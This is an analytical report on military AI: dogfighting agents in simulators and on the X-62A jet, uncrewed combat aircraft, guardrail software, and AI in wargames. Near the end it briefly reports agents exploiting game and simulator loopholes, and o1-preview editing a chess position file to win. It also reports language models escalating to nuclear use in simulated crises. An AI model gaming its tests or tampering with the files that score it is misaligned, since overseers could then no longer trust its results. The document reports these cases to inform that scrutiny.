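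Humanoid robots are the most ambitious attempt to replace human hands as well. The US Army's xTechHumanoid contest drew 103 proposals, and nine finalists demonstrated their technology at the Quantico Marine base on 9 and 10 September 2026, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026). Only one of the five winners built a humanoid, which combines AI with human control. The other winning entries were two power systems, fingertip sensors that detect pressure and slipping, and command software, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). The Army group behind the contest plans to work next on the power and energy limits that could keep such robots out of the field.

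Public demonstrations give a more flattering impression. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, a robot broke the humanoid record for the 100 metres, but officials had to put out a fire on a robot that had hit the barrier at the end of the final. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told OPB that the real measure of progress would be humanoids that "do work autonomously for hours" in warehouses and factories (*A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly*, 2026). A supply point near the front may lack the flat floors, good light and mains electricity of a warehouse.

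## What happened when dogfighting agents moved from the simulator to real jets?

Air combat is where agents like those that play games have moved furthest from the simulator into full-size military machines. Ground crews fuel and load the aircraft, so the agent never has to handle objects. It mostly has to fly, which policies learn better than recognition or object handling. The United States has published the most about such tests, and the main steps are placed on the five-stage scale below.

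| Date | What the agent flew | Opponent | Where the opponent's position came from | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Simulated F-16 with a human pilot | Simulator | 1 |
| December 2022 | X-62A, a modified F-16 | Simulated aircraft | Software | 2 |
| 2023 | X-62A | Crewed F-16 | Data link from the F-16 | 2 |
| April 2026 | X-62A | Crewed T-38 trainer | Infrared sensor on the X-62A | 3 |

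### Five wins in a simulator

The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020 led up to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme to build pilots' trust in combat software. DARPA wanted to know whether an algorithm could learn close-range air combat at all. It picked eight teams, including a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory organised the contest, and its staff describe it in DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), *AlphaDogfight Trials*. They built the arena around JSBSim, an open-source flight model, and supplied practice opponents that ranged from an aircraft flying straight and level to an agent trained by self-play.

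At the first trial, in November 2019, the teams' agents struggled just to fly. By January they were making moves that pilots recognised. The eventual winner, Falco, from the small company Heron Systems, trained for about five weeks and billions of fights against a league of 102 different agents, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. These agents had different rewards, control methods and network designs. This variety guards against the weakness of the drone pursuer, which had only chased a fleeing partner and could not catch one that hovered.

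In the August 2020 final, Falco beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16 to 4. Falco then fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco won all five fights, which took about ten minutes in total. Five fights are a small sample, but Banger lasted beyond the opening passes only in the fifth.

The simulator gave Falco the exact position and motion of both aircraft at every moment, while a real pilot never has perfect information about the other jet. DeMay and colleagues list this "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features. Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast, called the agent's aim "superhuman" but, according to Aviation Today (2020), cautioned that the contest was still far from real F-16 combat training.

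The laboratory tried to make the fight even by giving Banger similar information through a virtual-reality headset, which displayed the range, the closing speed and an enlarged image of the opponent. But Banger had to read the display and turn what he saw into hand movements, while Falco received numbers it could use directly. Unlike a pilot in the air, though, Banger did not have to endure the force of the turns.

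The gun was simplified too. A fighter did damage by holding its opponent inside a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, about 52 feet across at the far end, or roughly the length of an F-16. No agent had to decide when to fire. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, said that data for learning when to fire were "really sparse". Falco issued new commands about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to issue fifty, and it planned its path about three seconds ahead to keep its nose steady. In head-on passes, where both jets did damage, Falco usually kept its opponent in its cone for longer.

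Head-on passes decided most of the simulated fights. US training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid gun shots at angles above 135 degrees, where zero is directly behind the target and 180 is nose to nose. The simulator did not enforce either limit. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed ACE, said both aircraft "were violating routinely". The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) compared the fights to "playing chicken".

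The rules would not apply in a war, so Falco's tactic was not cheating. Banger argued that years of obeying the rules leave a pilot reluctant to fly at another aircraft, and that the agent exploited this. He had a point, but the reluctance is also sensible. A pilot who collides in a simulator loses a round, while two real jets approaching at a combined 1,200 miles an hour cover 500 feet in less than a third of a second. The contest therefore showed that an agent can out-aim an expert when it knows exactly where he is and is in no real danger when it passes close to him.

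Banger could learn during the event, which the organisers did not let the agents do, and he adapted in the fifth and last fight. He took it down toward the minimum altitude, probably hoping that Falco would descend below it. Bell said that in earlier trials Heron's agents had done so in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron had fixed the fault before the final, and Banger lost again. He might have found a different fault if he had flown fifty fights instead of five.

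### An agent at the controls of a real jet

DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small drones before moving to full-size aircraft, but it skipped the drones and saved a year or more, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The X-62A, or VISTA, made this possible. It is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses for experiments. Its computers can make it handle like other types of aircraft, and a safety pilot on board can switch the agent off.

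Between 1 and 16 December 2022, agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), agents from ACE's developers fought simulated opponents at close range in one set of tests. In the other, agents from the laboratory's own programme fought one simulated opponent at a time beyond visual range. Engineers could swap agents in minutes, and revise an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours.

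The agents flew a real jet against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. As with the fixed-wing drone team's virtual targets, this tested the agents' flying but not their sensing. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE by then, said the team had no major problems but did find "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not publish the size of those differences. The flights put learned air combat at stage 2 of the five-stage scale.

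In 2023 the agents flew against a real F-16 with a pilot in it. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, made in less than a year, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The agents flew a research aircraft with an unusual arrangement for approving changes quickly, and the line count does not separate changes to the agents from changes to the software around them. Still, the policies clearly needed a great deal of further engineering to go from the simulator to the air.

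The pilots worked up from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and finished with the hardest cases, nose-to-nose passes. In these, the two jets, closing at 1,200 miles an hour, came within 2,000 feet of each other, a little over a second apart at that speed. That distance was four times what training rules require, and the passes were much more cautious than the simulated fights of 2020. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the live tests continued in 2024. That May, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat while an agent pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

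The agent still did not have to find its opponent. At a 2024 press briefing reported by TWZ, a defence news site, Hefron said engineers had fitted pods to both jets so that the F-16 continuously sent its position and motion to the X-62A. He said these data were noisier than a simulator's and called the arrangement a step toward sensing.

Noise and delay matter a great deal to an agent whose best skill is precise aim. An aircraft crossing at 600 miles an hour moves 44 feet in a twentieth of a second. If the agent's data arrives that late and it does not correct for the delay, it aims 44 feet behind its target. At 3,000 feet, the simulated gun's cone extended only 26 feet from its centre. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said that even with near-perfect data the team encountered "many differences from the simulation environments".

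The tests therefore had one feature of stage 4, an opponent free to turn, climb and try to win, but they remain at stage 2 because that opponent reported its own position throughout, which no enemy will do. The X-62A needed these reports because it had no sensors at the time that could follow another jet in every direction. A fighter's nose radar covers only a cone ahead of it, and dogfighting jets spend much of their time outside each other's cones.

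Nobody outside the programme knows who won. Valpiani declined to say, citing "national security reasons". The Air Force did disclose that the safety pilots never had to switch off the agent during the dogfights. This is decent evidence that the agents obeyed the test's limits over a small number of carefully staged fights. It doesn't show whether Falco's advantage carried over to a real aircraft, because an agent that flew timidly and lost every fight would have had the same safety record.

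Officials' views on what dogfighting proves differ less than the headlines did. One person familiar with the Air Force's work told TWZ that software able to dogfight "can do pretty much anything else". Tim Grayson, then a DARPA director, had said nearly the opposite in 2020. He called dogfighting a closed problem that an algorithm can learn well, and thought machines were a long way from the more intuitive work of managing a battle. Valpiani's account combines these views. Dogfighting is a good test because it is dangerous, which makes it a serious test of whether pilots can trust the software, and because the Air Force thoroughly understands it, including the tactics and what human mistakes look like. But experts can also accurately simulate a problem they understand that well, and most air warfare is harder to understand and simulate.

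### From a data link to a sensor

People in the programme knew well that the agents lacked real sensors. In May 2025 an Air Force test pilot published a simulator in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, partly because he thought testing was too slow. He wrote that the X-62A still did not include real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, or any mission other than air combat, and that the programme had fixed in advance what the agents could observe and do.

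Lockheed Martin had been working toward the first item with separate tests. In June 2024 the company announced in *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI For Air-To-Air Tactical Intercepts* that an agent had flown an L-29 jet trainer against a virtual opponent. The agent chose a heading, speed and altitude, and other software controlled the stick and throttle. The same layered design let a policy trained on the F-16 fly other aircraft in simulation. In February 2026 the company announced that another agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*. The missiles were almost certainly simulated, since the X-62A flies with people on board.

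In April 2026, in a test series called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that crewed fighters already use to find other aircraft by their heat. The pod tracked a T-38, a crewed training jet, and passed the track to an agent, which steered the X-62A into position to attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, after three months of integration and ground tests. Earlier tests had relied more heavily on simulated target information, according to Ryan's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (2026).

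Accounts differ on how the target was found in the older tests. Chase Kohler, spokesman for the test wing, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people had locked on to the opponent while the agent flew, whereas in HAVE HEAT the software locked on by itself (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*). Hefron had described a data link. Both could be true of different flights. Either way, the agent's own aircraft had to find the opponent in HAVE HEAT but not in the older tests.

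This step, from stage 2 to stage 3, is bigger than it may appear. When the target reported its position, the information could be late or slightly wrong, but it was always available and always about the right aircraft. An infrared sensor can lose the target behind cloud or lock on to another hot object. It also measures direction but not distance directly. A small aircraft nearby and a large one far away can follow the same line across the sky, so software has to estimate the range, for example from how the direction changes as its own jet turns. An agent trained only on exact positions would be unprepared for these problems.

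The division of labour in HAVE HEAT makes the step somewhat smaller. The pod tracked the target and the agent acted on the result, a split like the Delft racing drone's. This is sound engineering, but the learned part of the system still did not interpret images. The agent also did not have to tell friend from enemy, since the T-38 was the only target.

The published accounts also do not describe the T-38 as trying to get away, whereas the small fixed-wing interceptor faced a target that made evasive turns. A pilot who knows he is being tracked by infrared can point his engines away from the sensor, fly into cloud, drop flares that burn hotter than his engines, or leave the sensor's field of view. He may also have a wingman or shoot first. Until the Air Force tests HAVE HEAT's agent against an opponent doing these things, no one can tell from its 27 successes how often it would fail.

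The figure of 27 intercepts is hard to interpret because neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force said how many the agent attempted, how far away the T-38 was at the start or how close the X-62A had to get for an intercept to count. The agent could have succeeded in all 27 attempts or in 27 of 50, for example.

### Limits that the agent cannot override

A second series, HAVE HOLIDAYS, ran in parallel. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the series put an agent from a smaller outside company on the X-62A, added new chips for processing sensor data, and tested stronger rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its operators set. Such rules are a large part of why people are willing to ride in a jet flown by a neural network.

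*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one way of building them, which its developers tested on the X-62A with a human pilot in place of an agent. The method, called a control barrier function, starts with a number h that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. For a minimum altitude, h can simply be the height above it. The software then checks that h never shrinks too quickly, which in the simplest version means

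dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant that the engineers choose. If α is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 5,000 feet above the limit may descend at up to 500 feet a second, but one 500 feet above it may descend at only 50. The closer the aircraft gets, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses. When a command would break the rule, the software makes the smallest change that satisfies it, and otherwise leaves the command alone. In the flight tests this enforced limits on altitude, on the force of turns and on the area in which the jet could fly.

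With this method, the safety of the flight no longer depends on what the neural network has learned. A badly trained agent may lose the fight, but the software will not let it fly into the ground, provided that the engineers have correctly described how the jet responds to its controls. The method works only for limits that someone can write as a formula, and nobody can write a formula that rules out attacking the wrong aircraft. These guardrails therefore make an agent safer to fly but do not change its judgement about targets.

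The X-62A's next upgrade is a radar, RTX's PhantomStrike. Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine that installation, ground tests and a few flights should be finished by the end of 2026, with more elaborate tests in early 2027. When the Air Force first asked companies for a radar in 2024, it wanted software that could process the raw signals and direct the sensor in combinations that a person could not achieve, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). An agent with that control would have to decide where to look, which no stage of the dogfighting work has required.

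### Several jets beyond visual range

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported that by September 2026 AI systems "routinely" flew mock dogfights within visual range, and that the next step was combat at longer distances. DARPA has a programme for this, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), with a small fleet of test jets.

A joint project called VENOM is converting six ordinary F-16s to fly under AI control. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was controlling one of them in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The conversion kit connects to the jet's flight controls and sensors without altering its core software, and the pilot can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. Six jets can fly more tests than a single X-62A, and they can fly them together. They also carry a fighter's normal sensors, which the X-62A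 had been limited by lacking. The announcement describes no engagement with another aircraft, so VENOM has not yet produced a combat result that would help measure the gap between game-playing agents and fielded systems.

Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* describes a plan to progress from single aircraft to several over the next 12 to 24 months, a period that would end between the summers of 2027 and 2028.

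Combat beyond visual range needs much less agility than a dogfight, but it is harder in nearly every other way, partly because the agent has less information. A one-degree sensor error misplaces a target by 17 metres at a range of 1 kilometre, and by more than a kilometre at 60 kilometres. Radar can measure distance well, but switching it on reveals its position to the other side. Each aircraft therefore has to act on incomplete information that it can improve only at some risk.

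Missiles also delay the consequences of each decision. A missile averaging a kilometre a second takes a minute to cover 60 kilometres, and in that minute a target flying at 300 metres a second can move 18 kilometres. The firing aircraft may have turned away long before anyone knows whether the shot worked. In a dogfight, Falco could detect damage mounting within a second of pointing its nose correctly, whereas an agent fighting at long range has to learn which of many earlier choices led to a hit or a loss.

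More aircraft make combat harder to track. Two against two gives four pairs of opponents, and four against four gives sixteen, not counting missiles. Enemies can also deceive by jamming, sending decoys, or letting one aircraft be seen while another approaches with its radar off. Game-playing agents have faced hidden information and deception too. AlphaStar played StarCraft II without seeing most of the map, against opponents who tried to mislead it.

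The StarCraft agent trained in a simulator identical to the game it would play, but a combat agent has no exact simulator of real combat. This may be the most serious difficulty. Engineers know how an F-16 flies, so a dogfight simulator can be quite accurate. They don't know exactly how a rival's radar, missile or jammer performs, because the rival keeps it secret and may change it. Bounds based on simulator error, such as the simulation lemma, don't help when that error is unknown, and flying the agent against one's own jets won't reveal it. Varying the simulated enemy widely in training would help, but it would also tend to make the agent cautious, as such variation did with racing drones.

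The published research is at an early stage. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) summarises a Brazilian doctoral thesis that trained policies for fights of two F-16s against two in the Brazilian Air Force's simulator. The policy replaced only the part of a hand-written program that conducts the engagement, and chose a heading and speed to hold for about five seconds. The original rules still handled collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base.

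In early experiments by Dantas and colleagues, agents that each pursued their own reward got in each other's way and left the formation exposed. The researchers then gave the whole team one reward for pointing at opponents that were pointing elsewhere. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres, which nobody had programmed. The comparison used reward and the pilots' opinions, not win rates. All aircraft stayed at 25,000 feet and the opponents followed fixed rules, so the policy may have learned to beat only a predictable enemy, as Dantas and colleagues acknowledge.

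AFRL's agents flew the real X-62A in one-on-one combat beyond visual range against a simulated opponent as early as December 2022. Long-range combat by a single jet is therefore at stage 2 in the American tests, and combat by teams of learned agents is at stage 1.

Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and AIR's programme manager, said AI could help people manage the complexity of long-range combat, but that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI". He left the post that month. His successor, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, spoke of an opportunity to create "dominant autonomy". That is still a goal, and the evidence so far fits Valpiani's description.

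### The drones that are meant to use it

The Air Force intends to put such autonomy into Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters and take direction from their crews. It has ordered two types into production, General Atomics's FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, and plans for F-22 pilots to be the first to control them from the air. In 2024 the service expected the first of more than 1,000 AI-enabled warplanes to be operating by 2028. It now hopes to begin fielding CCAs by 2030, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'*.

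The same article makes the connection with HAVE HEAT. An uncrewed jet with an infrared sensor can fly ahead of the crewed ones and find targets without revealing itself by using radar, and the Air Force wants its first CCAs to do this. The Air Force and General Atomics had already used an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, to detect and track targets automatically with the same type of pod. In July 2026 the Air Force took early versions of both CCAs to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for an operational test to work out tactics and procedures.

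Both types have also fired missiles. The FQ-44's prototype launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a virtual target in July (Ведмеденко, 2026, *Беспилотный истребитель США впервые произвел выстрел ракетой "воздух-воздух" AMRAAM*). The FQ-42's prototype fired one from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert in November. Cristina Stassis (2026) writes in Military Times that its target was also digital.

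These missile shots tested different abilities from the dogfights. According to an Air Force statement quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026), the earlier flights with inert missiles had checked how the aircraft handled, whether the data link to the weapon worked and whether the jet carried out its operator's commands exactly. An uncrewed jet needs all of that, but a remotely controlled aircraft with no learned software could pass the same tests. The uncrewed jets that have fired missiles were carrying out commands, and the evidence for learned air combat still comes from F-16s with pilots on board. The Air Force has not yet shown learned air combat in an uncrewed jet that fires missiles.

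The Air Force expects people to authorise lethal attacks for the foreseeable future. TWZ describes this as having a person at least "on the loop", but requiring a person to approve every attack would put them in the loop and make a CCA semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, however well it flew. Leaving these decisions to people fits the evidence, because agents have shown that they can fly a jet into an attacking position but there is almost no evidence on how well they choose whom to attack.

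### Flights outside the United States

Other countries have made comparable flights but published less detail about them. Sweden's came closest to AIR's subject. In June 2025, Saab, which makes the Gripen fighter, and the German company Helsing announced that Helsing's agent, Centaur, had flown a Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June. The agent manoeuvred beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire, and on the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. If the Gripen E tracked that jet with its own sensors, Sweden reached stage 3 about ten months before HAVE HEAT, and at longer range. The pilot still decided whether to shoot, as an American CCA operator would.

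China's best-known published test was much smaller. In 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese researchers had put an agent on board a small uncrewed aircraft, and that it took about 90 seconds to beat a similar aircraft flown by a person on the ground. That person could not feel the aircraft move or look around freely, so the result is not comparable to beating a pilot in a fighter jet. China's military may well have flown larger tests without announcing them. American officials did not say who won the American test in 2023.

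Rogoway notes that Turkey and Australia have fired air-to-air missiles from their own uncrewed jets. Turkey's Kizilelma shot down a real flying target with a radar-guided missile, something neither American prototype had tried by the end of November 2026.

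## What do militaries use game engines and wargame simulators for?

The dogfighting agents learned in a simulator that computes how two aircraft move. Armed forces also simulate whole campaigns, and they use simulators of all sizes for three jobs. They train the software that flies or drives a vehicle, using the simulator's images and physics. They play wargames, in which people or agents command many units against an opponent. They also test plans, usually by running each one many times to see where it fails. An agent that wins a wargame may be unable to fly an aircraft, and a simulator with realistic images may not model how battles are won.

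| Tool | What it computes | Typical military use |
|---|---|---|
| Unreal Engine and Unity, commercial game engines | Realistic images, collisions and simple physics | Practice for cameras and vehicle software |
| JSBSim | The forces on one aircraft and its resulting motion | Training flight agents, as in AlphaDogfight |
| AFSIM (Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling) | Many aircraft, ships, sensors and weapons at once | Comparing weapons, tactics and plans |
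| Command Professional Edition, the professional version of a commercial strategy game | Air and naval operations across a region | Wargames and officer training |
| StarCraft II | Fictional armies fighting in real time | Research on command |

### Simple simulators for vehicles

DARPA's TIAMAT programme (Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies) tries to narrow the gap between simulation and reality with deliberately crude simulators. DARPA (2023) argued that an agent trained in one highly detailed simulator adapts to details that do not match reality, and proposed using several simple simulators that share only the meaning of the task, such as its rules of engagement.

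Suppose an agent has to scout a village without being seen. It might train in two simulators, one a flat grid and the other a cartoonish 3D town with odd gravity. It can't succeed in both by exploiting the physics of one, so it has to learn something that works in both, such as staying out of lines of sight. Domain randomisation is similar, but it varies the settings of one simulator, while TIAMAT varies the simulator itself.

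DARPA's programme aims to transfer a skill to a real machine on the same day, while current methods take weeks or months. ExecutiveGov reported a plan for two 18-month phases, with six teams cut to three after the first. *From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) presents the programme as a vision, and same-day transfer remains a goal. The approach seems better suited to teaching tactics than control. A crude simulator can teach a drone to stay behind buildings but not the right hover throttle, so separate software would still have to fly the drone.

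### Agents that command units

StarCraft II became a stand-in for military command partly because DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, released tools in 2017 that let programs play it. AlphaStar learned to direct dozens of units while the enemy's plan was hidden, which is a real part of command. But StarCraft units obey instantly, report accurately and never run out of ammunition, and a factory produces a new tank in under a minute.

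In 2024 Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory used a modified version of StarCraft II to test COA-GPT, a planner named after "courses of action", the military term for alternative plans. They adjusted the game's units to resemble real ones in speed, range and firepower. OpenAI's GPT-4 models received a written mission and a description of the terrain and forces, and returned a plan within seconds. A person could then amend the plan in plain language. The game's own software controlled the enemy. The plans scored higher than those of agents trained by reinforcement learning, but they lost more friendly troops. Whether the higher scores justified those losses depends on how many points are deducted for each lost unit, which the researchers had to choose.

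The most convincing win against a human expert came in Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, an agent trained for a few thousand dollars that learned by self-play and also searches ahead during a game. According to *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of the match, it beat Niemeijer, the four-time world champion, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. Niemeijer knew that the agent's strategy would not change, so he could look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly, as researchers had done with the Go programs. Twenty games may not be enough to find one, but the result is strong evidence that agents can cope with hidden information when the rules are exact.

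The US Marine Corps' "Mindgame" tournament will pit service members, government civilians and contractors against an AI agent from the company Strategy Robot in the military simulator Command Professional Edition. The scenarios include drone swarms and carrier strike groups, and the tournament is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). The Marine Corps says the agent adapts under uncertainty and does not follow a script. Novices as well as experienced wargamers can apply, so a high win rate for the agent would prove little if it came mostly from beating novices.

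Language models have a different weakness in wargames, where their fluent account of a battle can hide an illegal move. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre had models play a complete wargame by themselves in November 2025. The Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that they told a coherent story but made "critical procedural failures". In a second test, alongside people, the models were better at teaching the rules than at carrying them out. Compliance improved significantly after the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format, but the Centre published no scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

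Other experiments have put language models in charge of simulated governments. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared players simulated by language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models' choices shifted with their instructions. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between pairs of recent models, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of them.

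League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why AI models escalate in such games. The cause could be the model's training, the wording of its instructions or the game itself, and counting simulated nuclear strikes cannot separate these. Players, whether models or students, may also behave differently from a president because they lose nothing when a simulated city is destroyed.

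All of these results are stage 1 evidence, but they concern deciding, which the dogfighting agents never had to do. The players in Payne's and Lamparth's games also chose among national policies, which is far from controlling a weapon.

### Chinese wargame agents

China has pursued agents for military wargames since at least 2017, when CASIA-Prophet, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, beat eight finalists of a national wargaming competition seven games to one. The finalists were strong amateurs and military players, but eight games is a small sample, and the game's rules and map were known in advance.

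In 2024 the South China Morning Post described an "AI commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College that takes the top command role in large simulated exercises when senior officers are unavailable. Its developers modelled it on an experienced, steady strategist and limited its memory so that it would forget things as a person does. The researchers confined it to the laboratory.

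Researchers at Xi'an Technological University later reported that a planning system based on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. That figure measures only speed, not whether the assessments were right. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) quotes a report by two American organisations, Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which found that some Chinese companies developing combat simulation and decision aids had won contracts with the military. None of this shows how well the Chinese armed forces' own agents play.

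### What the Pentagon's programmes have delivered

The American programmes aim mostly to test plans, because current methods are slow. People need weeks to organise a wargame and can usually play it only once or twice. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that experts at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory also find high-end simulators such as AFSIM slow, even though these can play out a scenario without people. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) reports that the laboratory has added language models to AFSIM to reduce the work.

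Thunderforge was an early attempt to put AI agents into this process. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from technology companies, chose Scale AI in March 2025 to lead the project with Anduril and Microsoft, as Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported. Several agents each critique a war plan from the viewpoint of a different military domain and flag weaknesses planners may have missed.

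US Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these tools in an exercise in mid-2025. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, told Defense One that the command was using a language model to assess courses of action and wanted one that could eventually follow a fight in progress. After the exercise, IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* described the project as still in its early stages, with access to internal databases and military simulators planned for later. The exercise doesn't show that the tools improved the command's plans. The right test is to compare staffs with and without agents, which Scale AI has itself called for in every major wargame that uses AI.

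The Air Force's WarMatrix connects existing models and data and uses AI to speed up the analysis between moves, while people judge the outcome. Its first operational use was a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 participants completed more than six moves, each representing 24 hours. The Air Force says the game produced useful insights for its leaders, but it has not published them or a comparison with an ordinary wargame.

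In August the government awarded Code Metal $80 million to develop WarMatrix further. Code Metal (2026) promises that planners will be able to develop and evaluate courses of action in "hours rather than months". The company translates old simulation software into newer code and uses mathematical proofs to check that the new code behaves the same way. The proofs keep the translation from introducing errors, but any errors in the old model carry over. If the old AFSIM scenario overstated a missile's range, the new one would too.

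Ender's Foundry is the most ambitious of these efforts and the least visible. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, listed it among seven priority projects in its January AI strategy, alongside Swarm Forge and Agent Network. The project is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and create "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops", presumably meaning that both developers and units in the field would feed results back into the simulators. Each of the seven projects has one accountable leader and an aggressive timetable. The department has not published a simulator, exercise or score from Ender's Foundry, so for now it is only an announcement. The same is true of Special Operations Command's October agreement with Smack Technologies, which covers a prototype for joint military campaigning, according to DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new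 deal for AI prototype* (2026).

### Learning the designers' mistakes

Someone has to decide how a wargame turns orders into losses, and an agent trained on the game learns that person's theory of war. Two textbook equations show how much can depend on the choice. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked them out during the First World War. Let A and B be the number of units on each side, and a and b the effectiveness of each unit. If a battle is a series of duels, the side with the larger product wins, so A wins if

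aA > bB

If every unit can fire at any enemy, numbers count twice, because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more units. Side A then wins if

aA² > bB²

Suppose side A has 100 units, each twice as effective as one of side B's 150. If a simulator multiplies effectiveness by the number of units, A wins by 200 to 150. If it multiplies effectiveness by the square of that number, B wins by 22,500 to 20,000. An agent trained under the first rule would learn to favour quality, and one trained under the second would learn to favour numbers. Both agents might play perfectly under their own rules, even though a real battle might follow neither.

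Agents are also good at exploiting unintended consequences of a game's rules. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat gave his program Eurisko the rules of a science-fiction wargame in which players design fleets on a fixed budget. Most players brought about 20 ships. After many simulated battles, Eurisko settled on 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons, and Lenat won the national tournament with them. The organisers then changed the rules to reward mobility, but Eurisko won again the next year, partly by destroying its own damaged ships so they would not slow the fleet.

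Physics simulators have similar loopholes. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, agents learned to climb onto a box, grab it and "surf" over their opponents' walls, because the simulator let them push themselves and the box along even when their feet were off the ground. Falco's head-on gun attacks in the dogfighting contest were a milder case, because the simulator did not enforce the separation rules that real pilots train under.

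Language-model agents may exploit flaws in the software as well as in the rules. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview, when told to beat a strong chess program, sometimes edited the file that stored the position of the pieces. Planning agents that run simulators and read their files would need checks for similar behavior.

Such errors are harder to notice when a language model also judges the results. In an open-ended wargame, players describe their moves in words and an umpire proposes what happens. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, points out that a model in both roles determines both what an actor attempts and what becomes true in the game. His five failure modes include escalation caused by the umpire's rulings and the opacity of those rulings. He argues that no such game should inform planning or policy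 without an auditable case for its safety.

Fixed rules also have drawbacks. War Room (2026), an online journal of the US Army War College, notes that rigid teaching games can simplify a scenario until it is unrealistic. A few of the college's seminars used language models to speed up the umpiring. This replaces errors that anyone can find in a rulebook with errors that may change from one game to the next. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models can replace the players, because even a good imitation of human decisions would miss how strange people can be.

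### Correcting the model, or asking it for less

Defenders of simulation can reply that armies can correct the model with combat data. If a simulator assumes that 60% of drones reach their targets and records from the front show 30%, an engineer can change the number the same day. Ender's Foundry's feedback loops seem designed for this. In February 2026, DARPA asked for proposals for *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026), which is meant to keep a simulation of an individual vehicle in step with the real machine during tests.

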